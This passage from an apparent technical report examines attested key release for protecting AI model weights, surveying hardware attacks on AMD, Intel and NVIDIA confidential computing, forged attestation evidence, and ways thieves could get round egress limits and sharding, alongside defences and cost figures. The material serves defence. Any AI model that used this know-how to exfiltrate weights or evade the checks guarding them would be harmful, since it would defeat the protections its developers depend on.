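Firmware version 7 receives a key based on S_7. It can calculate S_6 by hashing, but it can't calculate S_8, because nobody can run the hash backwards. A broker that requires version 8 should therefore be safe from an attacker who breaks version 7. But someone who has S_255 can calculate the key for every version.

Shen and Qin first ran their own code on the AMD Secure Processor, which is a separate processor inside the main chip and signs the evidence. They exploited a flaw in the chip's built-in start-up code, which decrypts and loads the Secure Processor's firmware. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021, but nobody can change this code after the chip leaves the factory. An attacker who controls the host can write custom firmware to the motherboard's flash memory, and the flawed code will load it. The Secure Processor blocks software from reading the seed after startup,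 but it does not block changes to the fuses that store it, and the researchers found two ways to recover the seed by changing those fuses. They could then forge evidence for any firmware version.

AMD replied that no action was necessary, since the attack begins with a vulnerability it had already disclosed. This reply is unconvincing for key release, because AMD's protection against that vulnerability depended on old firmware being unable to pass as new firmware, and the stolen seed allows it to. The safest course for a model owner is to stop accepting evidence from Milan processors. Researchers had also extracted such seeds in 2021, but that attack disturbed the processor's power supply and required physical access.

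Shen and Qin tested the attack on AMD's EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, without an AI model. The attack still threatens model weights, because a key broker that accepts Milan evidence can't distinguish forged evidence from genuine evidence.

### Mior, SKYFALL and patched flaws in AMD processors

*Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack on SEV-SNP, from the research project behind Fabricked. Both attacks exploit how an AMD processor routes data between its parts. When a server starts, the AMD Secure Processor sets up a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Mior redirects the Secure Processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The startup checks pass, but the real protections are never set up. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, or forge valid evidence.

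This one attack therefore causes both kinds of failure. The attacker could take the weights from a server that already has them, or request the data key for a machine of their own.

*SKYFALL* lets privileged software on the host recover data from SEV-SNP guests by reading fragments left in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used values. It exploits gaps in AMD's defences against an earlier family of attacks, and AMD has assigned it CVE-2026-40671. A cryptographic key that passes through the cache is an obvious target, although *SKYFALL* lists guest data, microcode and protected system memory as demonstrated results, not model weights.

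AMD has already issued updates for Fabricked and three other attacks, according to Shen and Qin:

- StackWarp (2026) corrupts data or takes over the flow of a program inside a confidential virtual machine.
- CacheWarp (2024) returns parts of a virtual machine's memory to an earlier state.
- EntrySign (2025) lets an attacker install their own microcode, the low-level instructions that control how a processor works.

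EntrySign is the most far-reaching of these because it let attackers change the processor's microcode, which can undermine protections that every program on the processor relies on. AMD's processors are supposed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed, but weak cryptography in the signature check let attackers get around it.

AMD raised the security version number with these updates, so a model owner can require the fixed versions in the release policy. But a server patched against Fabricked may still be vulnerable to Mior, which redirects the traffic differently. Owners who use SEV-SNP need to check AMD's guidance on Mior and SKYFALL separately and raise the minimum version when a fix requires it.

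### Vulnerabilities in Intel TDX

Intel TDX has had serious software flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities found in a joint review by Google and Intel. One let a malicious hypervisor take complete control of a confidential virtual machine. The other four could leak confidential memory from the TDX module, the Intel software that manages these machines.

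The review concentrated on newer features, including live migration, which moves a running virtual machine from one server to another. These features and related changes had added 34,862 lines of code to the module. More code gives attackers more places to look for mistakes. A model owner may not need migration, since a server can fetch the key and load the weights again.

Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities in versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 of the module, depending on the processor. Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. Intel can lower the trust level that the evidence shows for older versions, so that a broker that checks this level will refuse unpatched servers. This check would not stop the TEE.fail attack, because the forged evidence there came from a fully updated machine.

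### Side channels that expose weights

A hypervisor can sometimes exploit repeating ciphertexts without an interposer. On older AMD processors, it can read a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory directly and watch for changes. HyperTheft, published in 2024, used this kind of information to extract the weights of neural networks running in TEEs.

HyperTheft is more relevant here than most side-channel attacks because it targeted model weights. It would be harder to apply to a large commercial model because most of the model's arithmetic runs on GPUs, where the hypervisor cannot look for traces of each calculation in the CPU's encrypted memory.

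On newer AMD processors, ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading the guest's encrypted memory. An operator can leave the feature off, but *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that the guest can require it. The hypervisor still controls when the virtual machine runs and can measure how long its operations take, so some information still leaks.

### Attacks on GPUs

The memory attacks above target the CPU and its memory modules. Several groups have studied ways to get weights from GPUs, with varying relevance to confidential servers.

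*GPUBreach* (2026) uses Rowhammer, in which a program reads certain memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring cells. The researchers used it to gain read access to all memory on an NVIDIA GPU, then read the weights of a language model that another user was running. They compared simple statistics, such as the average weight in each layer, with those of known models. Weights from the same model family had a similarity score of at least 0.99, while the listed scores for different families ranged from −0.20 to 0.29.

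This experiment took weights from a running inference process, which few attacks in this field have done. But it assumed the attacker and victim shared a GPU, which an owner of valuable weights can avoid by reserving whole GPUs. It also identified only the type of model and did not produce a working copy.

Attackers can also target the PCIe connection between the CPU and GPU. *CloakLM* (2026) cites Hermes, an attack that reconstructed neural networks exactly by recording traffic on this connection, without needing to interact with the GPU or the inference software. NVIDIA's confidential mode encrypts this traffic, so the risk is to servers that run without it.

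A chip emits electromagnetic signals while it calculates, and encryption does not hide them. *Kraken* (2026) found that these signals leak information about a language model's weights, even some distance from the chip. The researchers tested an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and their measurements at a distance showed only that the leakage exists. Extracting billions of weights this way would be very difficult. *Kraken* suggests a more realistic target, the much smaller set of weights that changes when someone fine-tunes a public model with an adapter.

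### Physical attacks and the vendors' threat model

Intel and AMD do not treat the interposer attacks as failures of their products. After TEE.fail, Intel repeated that such attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, as it states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD gave a similar answer to a report of memory aliasing by attackers with access to a motherboard.

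The vendors' position is at least consistent, since they designed these TEEs for data centres where the operator keeps intruders away from the machines, and did not promise protection against physical attacks. *AMD SEV-SNP* argues that TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM confirm the decision to exclude such attacks from the threat model.

Chuang and colleagues object that many people use TEEs because they do not want to trust the operator. On some blockchain networks, anyone can add a machine from anywhere if its attestation evidence is valid, so the only person guarding the machine against tampering may be an operator who wants to tamper with it.

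General descriptions of the technology encourage the same expectation. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that a TEE can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its own computers are calculating, before discussing TEE.fail. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) goes further. It lists a person with physical access among those who can read weights on an ordinary server, then presents Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode as preventing this. A model owner who took that literally would expect more protection than Intel offers.

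How much this matters depends on where the server is. *Physical integrity* describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. An outsider would have to get equipment past all of these, install it on a running server and retrieve the results, and several people might notice. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer quoted in the post, thinks it is a mistake to use confidential computing to remove the host from the trust boundary.

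For weights in a large cloud, the risk of physical attack comes mainly from insiders, governments and the cloud company itself. A small hosting company may have weaker controls. The risk is greatest when an owner installs a model on a customer's premises, because the customer can open the server in private and take as long as necessary. Many owners consider attested key release for this arrangement, where the vendors' assumption that the physical host is trustworthy is hardest to defend.

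## What limits the damage from a compromised host?

Attestation evidence identifies a server's software and processor type, but not where the server is or who can open its case. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone with a suitable Intel server can run Google's published firmware in a basement and produce evidence that looks just like evidence from a Google data centre.

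A custody endorsement adds the missing information through a signed statement about who physically controls a particular processor and whether they protect it from tampering. Owners can get similar information from a list they keep themselves.

### The identifier an attacker cannot change

Intel issues a certificate for each server's certification key, and the certificate contains an identifier unique to that platform, the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID). The attackers in TEE.fail stole such a key and could then sign any measurement or firmware version. They could not change the PPID, because Intel signs the certificate, so their forged evidence still identified the machine the key came from.

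A key broker can make use of this with one more rule. If C is the certificate, id(C) the identifier in it and L a list of trusted processors, the broker also requires:

id(C) ∈ L

If the broker releases the data key only to machines on a list, an attacker can't get it by buying a server, opening it and extracting its certification key, even though the signature, nonce and measurement all pass. The attacker has to steal the certification key of a machine on the list, rather than that of any machine of the right type. The broker must take the machine's identifier from Intel's certificate, because a forger can write anything in the rest of the evidence.

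The rule protects much less against attacks that need only software. An attacker who controls a listed server's hypervisor and knows a flaw like those in AMD's processors can forge attestation evidence from inside the guarded building.

### Five ways to vouch for a machine

#### The owner's own list

Chuang and colleagues recommend that users either check where a TEE is or, more strictly, give secrets only to processors they know are in secure places. Blockchain projects have moved in this direction. According to *Physical integrity*, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already controlled who could join or started to. Secret Network now admits machines hosted on Microsoft Azure automatically, while other machines need manual approval or a vote.

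The owner has to trust whoever compiles the allowlist and whoever guards the machines. The list is small, since 1,000 identifiers of 16 bytes take up 16 kilobytes. Keeping it current is harder, because a cloud customer normally does not choose the physical machine and the provider may move the work to another one after a fault. An allowlist therefore suits owners who buy their servers or rent whole ones for long periods.

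#### Identity from the cloud provider

Google now publishes a registry of its own TDX hosts, indexed by PPID and described in *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*. The broker looks up the PPID from the host's certificate and receives a record with the machine's location and the date Google last provisioned its attestation certificates. *Physical integrity* had earlier criticised Google for offering no such proof. Flashbots, a research group that builds TEE software for Ethereum, has added the check to its verification library.

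Google also writes a hash of the customer's project number, zone and virtual machine number into the evidence. This lets a broker tell the owner's virtual machine from one that another Google customer started with the same software. The hash would not stop forged evidence, because a forger can copy it into the part they sign. With the registry lookup, the broker would have refused the attacker's own machine.

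AWS signs the evidence for Amazon's Nitro Enclaves itself, so a stolen Intel key is useless against a broker that accepts only Nitro evidence. But Nitro does not encrypt memory and, as *Physical integrity* notes, offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access.

#### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Google's registry covers only Google. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, define a format that any hosting company can use. It works as follows:

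1. The company reads a server's Platform Instance Identity (PIID), an identifier that also appears in the server's evidence.
2. The company, or a service acting for it, signs a statement that ties the PIID to the owner's name, preferably an internet domain name.
3. The verifier compares the PIID in the evidence with the one in the statement and, if they match, reports the owner's name.
4. The broker's policy decides whether that owner may receive the key.

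The fourth step is easy to overlook. Under the specification, the verifier's result must not depend on the owner's name, so a matching endorsement shows only that somebody has claimed the machine. The broker needs its own list of trusted signers and acceptable owners. With that list, it would have refused a machine the attacker owned.

The name is the only claim in the endorsement, so a model owner has to find out separately about locks, guards and who else can enter the room. This matters most for facilities where many customers keep their own equipment.

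Intel's July 2026 specification is still a draft, but the company has released open-source tools that create and check endorsements. Flashbots chose Google's method because it was available, but would prefer Intel's because every provider could adopt it. When *Physical integrity* was written, nobody had announced an equivalent for AMD SEV-SNP.

#### The Proof of Cloud register

Some hosting companies can't or won't sign endorsements. The Proof of Cloud Alliance uses witnesses instead, who confirm that a particular provider controls a particular processor and record this in a shared register. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* lists iExec, Secret Network, Phala, Nillion and Oasis among the members, all of which use TEEs with blockchains.

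zkVerify (2025) describes the alliance's first ceremony, in which members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. They sent the machines random challenges, verified the TDX evidence as it arrived and compared hashes of their results. A broker that accepted only machines on such a register would refuse forged evidence from an unlisted machine. The broker's owner would still have to trust the ceremony's witnesses, and trust the hosting company afterwards.

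*Physical integrity* found that only this first level of the scheme was operating, that the public could not yet query the register, and that checking processors one at a time would not scale. The planned higher levels include cryptographic proof and continuous monitoring. For now, the method might work for an owner with a few machines, but not for one with thousands.

#### Cross-linking to a TPM

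A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, separate from the processor, that records hashes of the software a server starts and signs them with its own key. A cloud provider can certify that key, so the TPM's signature shows whose machine it is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses this signature to tie a confidential virtual machine to a provider's hardware.

The design compares two records of the same startup, which should agree. For example, the hash of the guest's kernel goes into both one of the processor's TDX registers and a virtual TPM that the host provides. The virtual machine also puts a hash of the TPM's key into its TDX evidence, which exposes an attempt to combine evidence from two machines. On servers where a customer runs the hypervisor, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor as it starts, and the TPM key works only if that measurement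 is correct.

The TPM design's main advantage over Intel's endorsement is that it checks the hypervisor. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that the endorsement leaves the host's software unchecked, but also describes the TPM design as harder to integrate. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's bare-metal TDX servers. AMD SEV-SNP lacks the registers the design needs. Phala's *Attestation Integration* describes a related arrangement in which dstack on Google's cloud combines TDX evidence with evidence from Google's virtual TPM.

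The owner has to trust both Intel and the cloud provider. On Google's ordinary confidential virtual machines, the virtual TPM is software that Google manages, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*.

An attacker could defeat weak cross-linking by renting a genuine cloud machine, starting the approved software on it and copying the hash of its TPM key into TDX evidence forged at home. The two sets of evidence would then appear to match. To prevent this, the TPM's signature should cover the same fresh public key as the TDX evidence, and only approved software should be able to request that signature. The broker can also check the PPID, which would reveal the attacker's processor.

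| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Would it have refused evidence forged with a key from the attacker's own machine? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's allowlist | Whoever compiles the list | Yes | Several blockchain projects use such lists |
| Google's registry | Google | Yes | Available for Intel TDX |
| Intel's endorsement | The hosting company or its signer | Yes, if the broker restricts signers and owners | Draft, with working tools |
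| Proof of Cloud register | Human witnesses | Yes, if the broker can consult it | Early |
| TPM cross-linking | The cloud provider | Only if the TPM signs the fresh public key or the broker also checks the PPID | Prototype |

### Trusting the operator again

A reader of *Physical integrity* objected that the post explains why TEEs can't be trusted, then recommends trusting a few cloud companies. If the system's safety depends on an operator's promise, the TEE seems to add little.

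The post's author replied that TEEs fail specifically when an attacker has the physical machine, and that an endorsement addresses this by showing that the machine is in a guarded data centre. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach make a similar distinction. They trust the provider to protect the hardware and issue correct certificates, but not with the data that passes through its software.

This works well against most of the attackers a model owner faces, because it leaves the owner unprotected only against people who can tamper with the hardware.

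It is a weaker answer when the provider itself is the attacker. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That argument assumes the attack would be discovered, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so the theft might go unnoticed. A leading model may also be worth more than an ordinary customer's data, which would increase the provider's potential gain. The post concedes that endorsements do not solve the problem of legal orders either. When a model runs on a customer's premises, an endorsement signed by the customer does not protect against that customer, so someone else would have to inspect and guard the machine.

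An endorsement also describes a machine only at a single moment. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data-centre operator could carry an endorsed machine out of the building, and it would keep passing checks until the endorsement expired or the provider updated its inventory.

### Revoking a stolen identity

If an owner learns that someone has extracted a server's key, the quickest response is to delete that server from the broker's list, but this protects only that owner. Other owners depend on the chip vendor to revoke the key's certificate. Intel's *DCAP ECDSA Orientation* describes an Intel service that supplies certificates for its processors and lists of revoked certificates. In Google's tutorial, the command that verifies TDX evidence has a separate setting for checking those lists, so a broker's developers should make sure it is on.

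Operators can also give an Intel processor a new identity by factory-resetting SGX, on which TDX attestation still depends. The reset generates a new PIID, so old endorsements no longer match the machine. *Physical integrity* concludes that evidence forged under the old identity will fail against current endorsements.

This is only true if the broker requires current endorsements. The thief still has the old key and its certificate, which both match the old PIID, and may have kept the old endorsement too. Bronk and colleagues define no way to revoke an individual endorsement. Intel's tool gives each one a five-year lifetime by default, so a thief who stole a key six months after the endorsement was signed could use the key and endorsement for another four and a half years, unless Intel revoked the certificate first.

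Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter endorsement lifetimes, which reduce this risk. If endorsements lasted a week, a stolen identity would stay valid for at most a week after the provider stopped renewing it. A provider can also sign the endorsements for each batch of machines under a separate intermediate certificate. Revoking that certificate cancels every endorsement in the batch, so with smaller batches, fewer uncompromised servers lose theirs.

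A reset does not remove the attacker's equipment. An attacker who still has physical access could extract the new key as easily as the old one. The operator should inspect the machine before resetting it, though retiring it may be safer.

### Changing keys after a theft

What the owner can still save depends on what the attacker has taken.

| What the attacker has | What the owner should do | What the owner cannot undo |
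|---|---|---|
| An attestation key | Remove the processor from the list and ask the vendor to revoke its certificate | Any release that forged evidence has already obtained |
| The wrapping key | Replace it and the data key, encrypt the weights again and delete the old files | Copies of the old files and wrapped data key |
| The data key | Choose a new data key, encrypt the weights again and delete the old files | Copies of the old files |
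| The unencrypted weights | Find and close the route the attacker used | The theft |

Replacing the wrapping key is not enough in the second case, because the attacker can still use the old key to unwrap any data key left in storage or a backup. The attacker can then decrypt the weights with that data key.

Encrypting a two-terabyte model again takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, or less if several machines divide the chunks between them. Finding every old copy takes longer, especially if customers or backup services have some. The owner also has to restart the servers or send them the new key.

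These measures help only if the attacker has not yet obtained both the data key and the encrypted file. If a data key has been released to a malicious host, the owner should therefore assume that the weights have been exposed. Replacing the key then protects future versions of the model, as long as they use different data keys.

### Authorisation that expires

In the basic design, a server that has received the data key can use it for as long as it runs. The Weight Custody Manifest instead requires the server to renew its authorisation at set intervals, as Siddique explains for the Agentic AI Foundation. A server that fails to renew in time must stop serving the model and wipe its key.

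If the renewal interval is an hour and the owner removes an approved build from the policy after finding a flaw in it, servers running that build will stop within an hour instead of continuing until their next restart. Renewal also lets an owner withdraw a model from a customer whose contract has ended.

Frequent renewal makes the broker busier and more critical. With hourly renewal, the 1,000 servers in the earlier example would make 24,000 requests a day instead of about 33. A broker outage longer than the renewal interval would shut down the whole service, whereas in the basic design an outage only prevents servers from starting.

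The server's own software has to carry out the shutdown. Siddique says that developers must connect renewal to the program that serves the model and to a suitable clock. Siddique adds that a change of state in the manifest's Python software does not prove that a production server has wiped its memory. The program should erase the decrypted weights as well as the key, because wiping only the key can leave the weights on the GPU.

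A hostile host can interfere with this because the hypervisor decides when a virtual machine runs. The hypervisor could pause the machine just before the authorisation expired. The program would then be unable to wipe anything, and the attacker could examine the memory for as long as the power stayed on. The paused server would miss its renewal, which should at least alert the owner.

None of this affects an attacker who already has the unencrypted weights. The instruction to stop goes to the approved program, but the attacker's copy runs elsewhere under software that never contacts the broker. Nor does it affect an attacker who obtained a key with forged evidence. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE does not claim to have solved that problem.

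### Quotas and alarms

A broker could limit how many times it releases a key. The owner of the service with 33 restarts a day might set a daily quota of 50. This would stop an attacker from collecting keys for hundreds of servers, but the attacker would need only one release to decrypt the whole model.

It would be more useful to compare each request with what the owner knows about the machine. The broker could apply these rules:

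- Release the key only if the owner's scheduling system expected the server to start.
- Refuse a processor that already holds the key and has not reported a shutdown.
- Raise an alarm if a server receives the key and never starts answering requests.

The second rule is particularly good at exposing forged evidence. If a thief uses the identity of a listed machine while the real one is running, one processor appears to start twice. To avoid this, the thief has to wait for a restart or cause one, which is easy for anyone who controls the host. But the thief must then either leave the real server offline or let it make a second request, and the owner could notice either.

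A restart can also be a sign of physical tampering, because fitting an interposer means removing a memory module, and technicians normally switch the server off first. After an unexplained loss of power, the broker could refuse the key until someone trusted had inspected the machine. Inspectors would need to know what to look for, since an interposer can be small, like the one used in DDRop. Cameras, locked racks and a rule that two people must be present would make it harder to install one unseen.

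### Better hardware

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds a device with sensors and erases its keys if someone opens or drills into it. Hardware security modules, which are small and store little data, already work this way. A server full of GPUs is much harder to enclose because it needs strong cooling, many cables and regular repairs. A false alarm would do less harm to a server, though, because it would erase only the server's copy of the key, which the server could request again after an inspection.

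An enclosure protects only the machine inside it. If the release policy accepted any processor of the same type, an attacker could extract a key from an unprotected one and use it to forge attestation evidence. The owner would therefore also have to limit key release to a list of the enclosed processors.

Stronger memory encryption, of the kind Intel dropped when it enlarged SGX's memory, would address the interposers more directly. It would need a counter and a check value for each block of memory, so that the ciphertext varies and the processor can detect old data. For example, an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte check value for every 64-byte block would use 25% more memory, or 500 gigabytes for two terabytes. The processor would also have to protect the counters and read them constantly. Chuang and colleagues say that combining these guarantees with large memories needs further research, and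 they expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

A more distant possibility is a chip that never stores its signing key. Small manufacturing differences make every chip unique, and a circuit can use them to regenerate a key whenever it is needed. Probing the chip tends to disturb those differences and destroy the key. *Physical integrity* describes a four-year programme to build such a signing chip. It also describes a complete new TEE, which still needs a feasibility study. Protecting the key would make attestation evidence harder to forge, but would not by itself hide weights moving between a processor and its memory.

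### Limiting outgoing traffic

An attacker who has read the weights still has to move them out of the data centre. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. Weights are much larger than a model's answers, so a limit can slow a thief without affecting customers. The security team can also block a connection if its traffic looks unusual. In May 2025 Anthropic called these controls preliminary and hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that stealing a model undetected would be very difficult.

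The time needed is the size of the model divided by the speed. For two terabytes at 10 megabytes per second:

2 × 10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time to move 2 TB | Share of the model moved in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB/s (one gigabit per second) | 4.4 hours | All of it |
| 10 MB/s | 2.3 days | 43% |
| 1 MB/s | 23 days | 4.3% |

At the lowest limit, a team that investigates within a day would stop the thief before a twentieth of the model had been copied. Ordinary traffic may fit easily under that limit. A server that produces 10,000 tokens per second, at roughly four bytes each, sends only 40 kilobytes of text per second. A thief who could send no more than that would need about 19 months to move the model.

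The limit has to cover all the servers together, because 100 compromised servers that could each send 1 megabyte per second would move the model in under six hours by sending different parts. A thief can also shrink the weights first by rounding each one from 16 bits to 4. This makes the model somewhat less accurate but four times smaller, which cuts a single server's transfer time from 23 days to about six.

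The most serious gap is that no practical limit on outgoing data would stop the theft of the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long. A thief who already has the encrypted weights outside the data centre needs only that key to read them. The owner therefore has to restrict the movement of encrypted copies as carefully as that of unencrypted ones.

The limit must also be enforced by equipment that the attacker does not control. An owner who rents servers may have to rely on the cloud provider for this, so the limit is little use if the provider is the thief. Anthropic's 2025 measures were not meant to stop state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Someone inside the building can avoid the network by copying the weights onto a drive. Two terabytes of weights fit on a single drive, and copying them at one gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes.

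### Giving each host part of the model

A large model often runs on several hosts, each of which needs only some of the weights. The owner could divide a two-terabyte model into eight parts of 250 gigabytes, encrypt each with its own data key, D_1 to D_8, and give each host only the key to its part. An attacker who read the memory of one host would get an eighth of the model, which is of little use without the rest.

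Forged evidence defeats this protection if the policy checks only software. Every host may run the same approved program, and even if they run different ones, an attacker with a stolen attestation key can claim any measurement. The attacker can ask the broker for D_1, then D_2, and so on, forging new evidence each time, and get all the keys in eight requests after attacking only one processor.

To prevent this, the owner has to tie each part to named machines. If L_i is the list of processors that may hold part i, the broker releases D_i only when:

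m is approved and id(C) ∈ L_i

No processor should be on more than one list. An attacker who steals a key from a host with part 3 can then use it to produce evidence only for D_3, and would have to steal a key from a machine on each of the eight lists to get every part. The processor's identifier must again come from the vendor's certificate, or the attacker could claim to be a different machine.

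With 1,000 servers, the owner could run 125 copies of the model, so each list would contain 125 processors. When a machine fails, its replacement should join the same list. Keeping each processor on one part permanently is safer, because if the owner later moves a processor from part 3 to part 5, someone who stole its attestation key earlier could collect the data keys for both parts.

The damage also depends on how the owner divides the model among hosts. If every host holds a slice of every layer, the hosts constantly exchange results, and an attacker who controls one may see enough inputs and outputs to calculate its neighbours' weights by the method described earlier for unencrypted GPU links. Giving each host a run of consecutive layers exposes less, because the attacker sees only what enters and leaves the compromised host's layers.

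Splitting a model across hosts works best against attacks that take effort on each machine. But the hosts are usually close together for fast communication, and an insider who needed 15 minutes per host could steal the parts held on eight of them in two hours. A software flaw that works on every host would expose all eight parts at once.

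## Who uses attested key release for weights, and what does it cost?

The best-documented AI services that run in attested TEEs protect customers' data from the company that runs the service. Apple and Meta built theirs for this purpose. So did Cohere, a Canadian AI company whose service launched in September 2026 (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Tools for releasing a key to model weights also exist, but their developers have published mostly documentation, worked examples and test results.

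| System | What it sets out to protect | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing | User data | In production |
| Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted | Prompts and responses | In production |
| Key-release services from AWS, Microsoft and Google | Anything the customer encrypts or restricts, including weights | Available to cloud customers |
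| NVIDIA's key-release flow | Weights and user data | Deployment guide, built on open-source software |
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | Weights | Open format, with limited hardware tests |
| Anthropic's trusted loader | Weights and user data | Described in 2025 as early research |

### Cohere's Model Vault

Model Vault gives each customer dedicated servers that run Cohere's models. The encrypted version pairs a confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode. Cohere registers the approved hardware and software values with Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verifier. The customer's software checks the verifier's result, then encrypts each prompt with a public key whose matching private key never leaves the TEE.

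As with Apple's service, the customer withholds a secret. Cohere supplies the model, so the party that might steal the weights is the cloud provider. A TEE that hides prompts from the provider also hides any weights in the same protected memory. But Cohere's *Security Model* covers the confidentiality of only prompts and responses, and it does not explain how the weights reach the server. If they arrived from an unencrypted disk, the provider could copy them from the disk without accessing the TEE.

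Cohere also lists attacks that need "deep physical access", such as power analysis and chip probing, as a remaining risk. These examples make the risk sound more remote than it is, because the TEE.fail attack needed only second-hand equipment and a board under a memory module.

Kerner reports that Cohere intends to publish its full serving stack so that auditors can confirm it does not log or export data. Auditors could also check the stack for a function that exports the model, so the plan would help protect weights as well as prompts.

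### Anthropic's plans for its own weights

Anthropic has said more than most about using this method for its own models, but its public documents describe research and plans. In its 2025 sketch of a trusted loader, Anthropic said the work was at too early a stage to predict what features would result. Writing about its joint paper with Anthropic, Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) called confidential computing a promising but still emerging way to secure weights.

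Anthropic's May 2025 account of its new security measures does not list attested key release. It says that employees who want access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and that the permission expires automatically. These rules restrict Anthropic's own staff, and the company could add attested key release to restrict the servers and their operators.

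According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, in February 2026 the company was considering several ambitious security research projects, including a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout the development of its models. By April it had chosen two others. One simulated working under extreme security, including isolated networks. The other produced a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which can detect that someone has replaced or altered a model but not that someone has copied it.

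By October the first project had led to a firmer plan, and Anthropic said it would deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Isolation makes it harder to send stolen weights out, but it does not by itself require a server to prove what software it runs before it receives a key.

### Measured slowdowns on processors and GPUs

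The overhead of running a model in a TEE depends heavily on whether the model fits on one chip. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Confidential LLM Inference*, using Meta's open Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared Intel's SGX and TDX with the same hardware without protection. They also compared a confidential NVIDIA H100 with an ordinary one, both in Microsoft's cloud.

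| Set-up | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One Intel processor, ordinary virtual machine | 1.8–5.4% |
| One Intel processor, SGX | 4.8–6.2% |
| One Intel processor, TDX | 5.5–10.7% |
| Two Intel processors, TDX | 12.1–23.8% |
| Two Intel processors, SGX | Up to 230% |
| One NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | 4.4–7.5% |

Part of the TDX slowdown comes from using a virtual machine, which a cloud customer would usually do anyway. TDX was 3.0–7.0% slower than an ordinary virtual machine. Across their tests of processors, Chrapek and colleagues found that throughput (tokens produced per second) fell by under 10% and latency (the wait for the next token) rose by under 20%. On a single processor, every set-up still produced text faster than an average person reads.

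Performance was much worse with two processors because data moving between them has to be encrypted and the software for SGX and TDX did not reliably keep data in the memory nearest to the processor using it. The 70-billion-parameter model needed both processors' memory and ran below reading speed. Turning on a setting that divides one processor's memory into zones, which normally speeds up machine learning, raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%.

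On the H100, the slowdown came mainly from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU and from starting each calculation. These delays stay roughly fixed as the amount of computation grows, so the slowdown was smaller when the GPU handled more requests at once or longer prompts.

These are small losses compared with homomorphic encryption, for which Chrapek and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 10,000 times. But the H100 figure is low partly because the chip offers less protection. Chrapek and colleagues, like elsiejang1, report that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. Its successor, the B100, does, and they expect this to add noticeable overhead. They could not measure it because no cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode when they wrote.

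#### Cost per token

Chrapek and colleagues also compared the cost of producing a million tokens with the 7-billion-parameter model, using Google Cloud's discounted spot prices for the processors. When the servers handled few requests at once, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a processor with TDX. The processor's advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests, and also with longer prompts.

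Intel, whose processors did better in the comparison, supplied hardware and some funding for the study. The result applies to a small model with light traffic. The owner of a leading model would normally run it on many busy GPUs, where the processor's advantage is least likely to hold.

For such an owner, the loss of throughput translates into extra machines. If each server loses a fraction x of its throughput, a service that used N servers now needs:

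N ÷ (1 − x)

An operator with 1,000 servers would need about 46 more to make up for a 4.4% loss, or about 81 more for a 7.5% loss. If each server has eight GPUs at roughly $30,000 each, the price Chrapek and colleagues give for an H100, the additional GPUs would cost about $11 million to $19 million. This estimate optimistically assumes that a server with eight GPUs slows down no more than a single GPU does.

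#### Models that need many GPUs

The two-terabyte model from earlier sections would need at least 22 of the 94-gigabyte H100s in the study just to hold its weights. The H100 does not encrypt its direct links to other GPUs, so protected traffic between GPUs has to pass through the host's processor.

Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for data passed between confidential GPU servers in this way, compared with 40 on ordinary ones. Encrypting the network traffic can add up to 90% overhead. They did not measure a large model under these conditions, but a link 13 times slower could slow it by far more than the few per cent they found on one GPU. The B100 adds encryption to the direct links, so an owner planning such a service should test on that generation or a later one before budgeting.

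### Start-up time

A server with an attested GPU has to obtain the key, decrypt the weights and move them through an encrypted channel before it can answer anything. The study did not time this, but the same two transfer rates allow a rough estimate:

| Amount loaded | At 40 GB/s | At 3 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 94 GB, enough to fill one H100 | 2.4 seconds | 31 seconds |
| 2 TB through a single channel | 50 seconds | 11 minutes |

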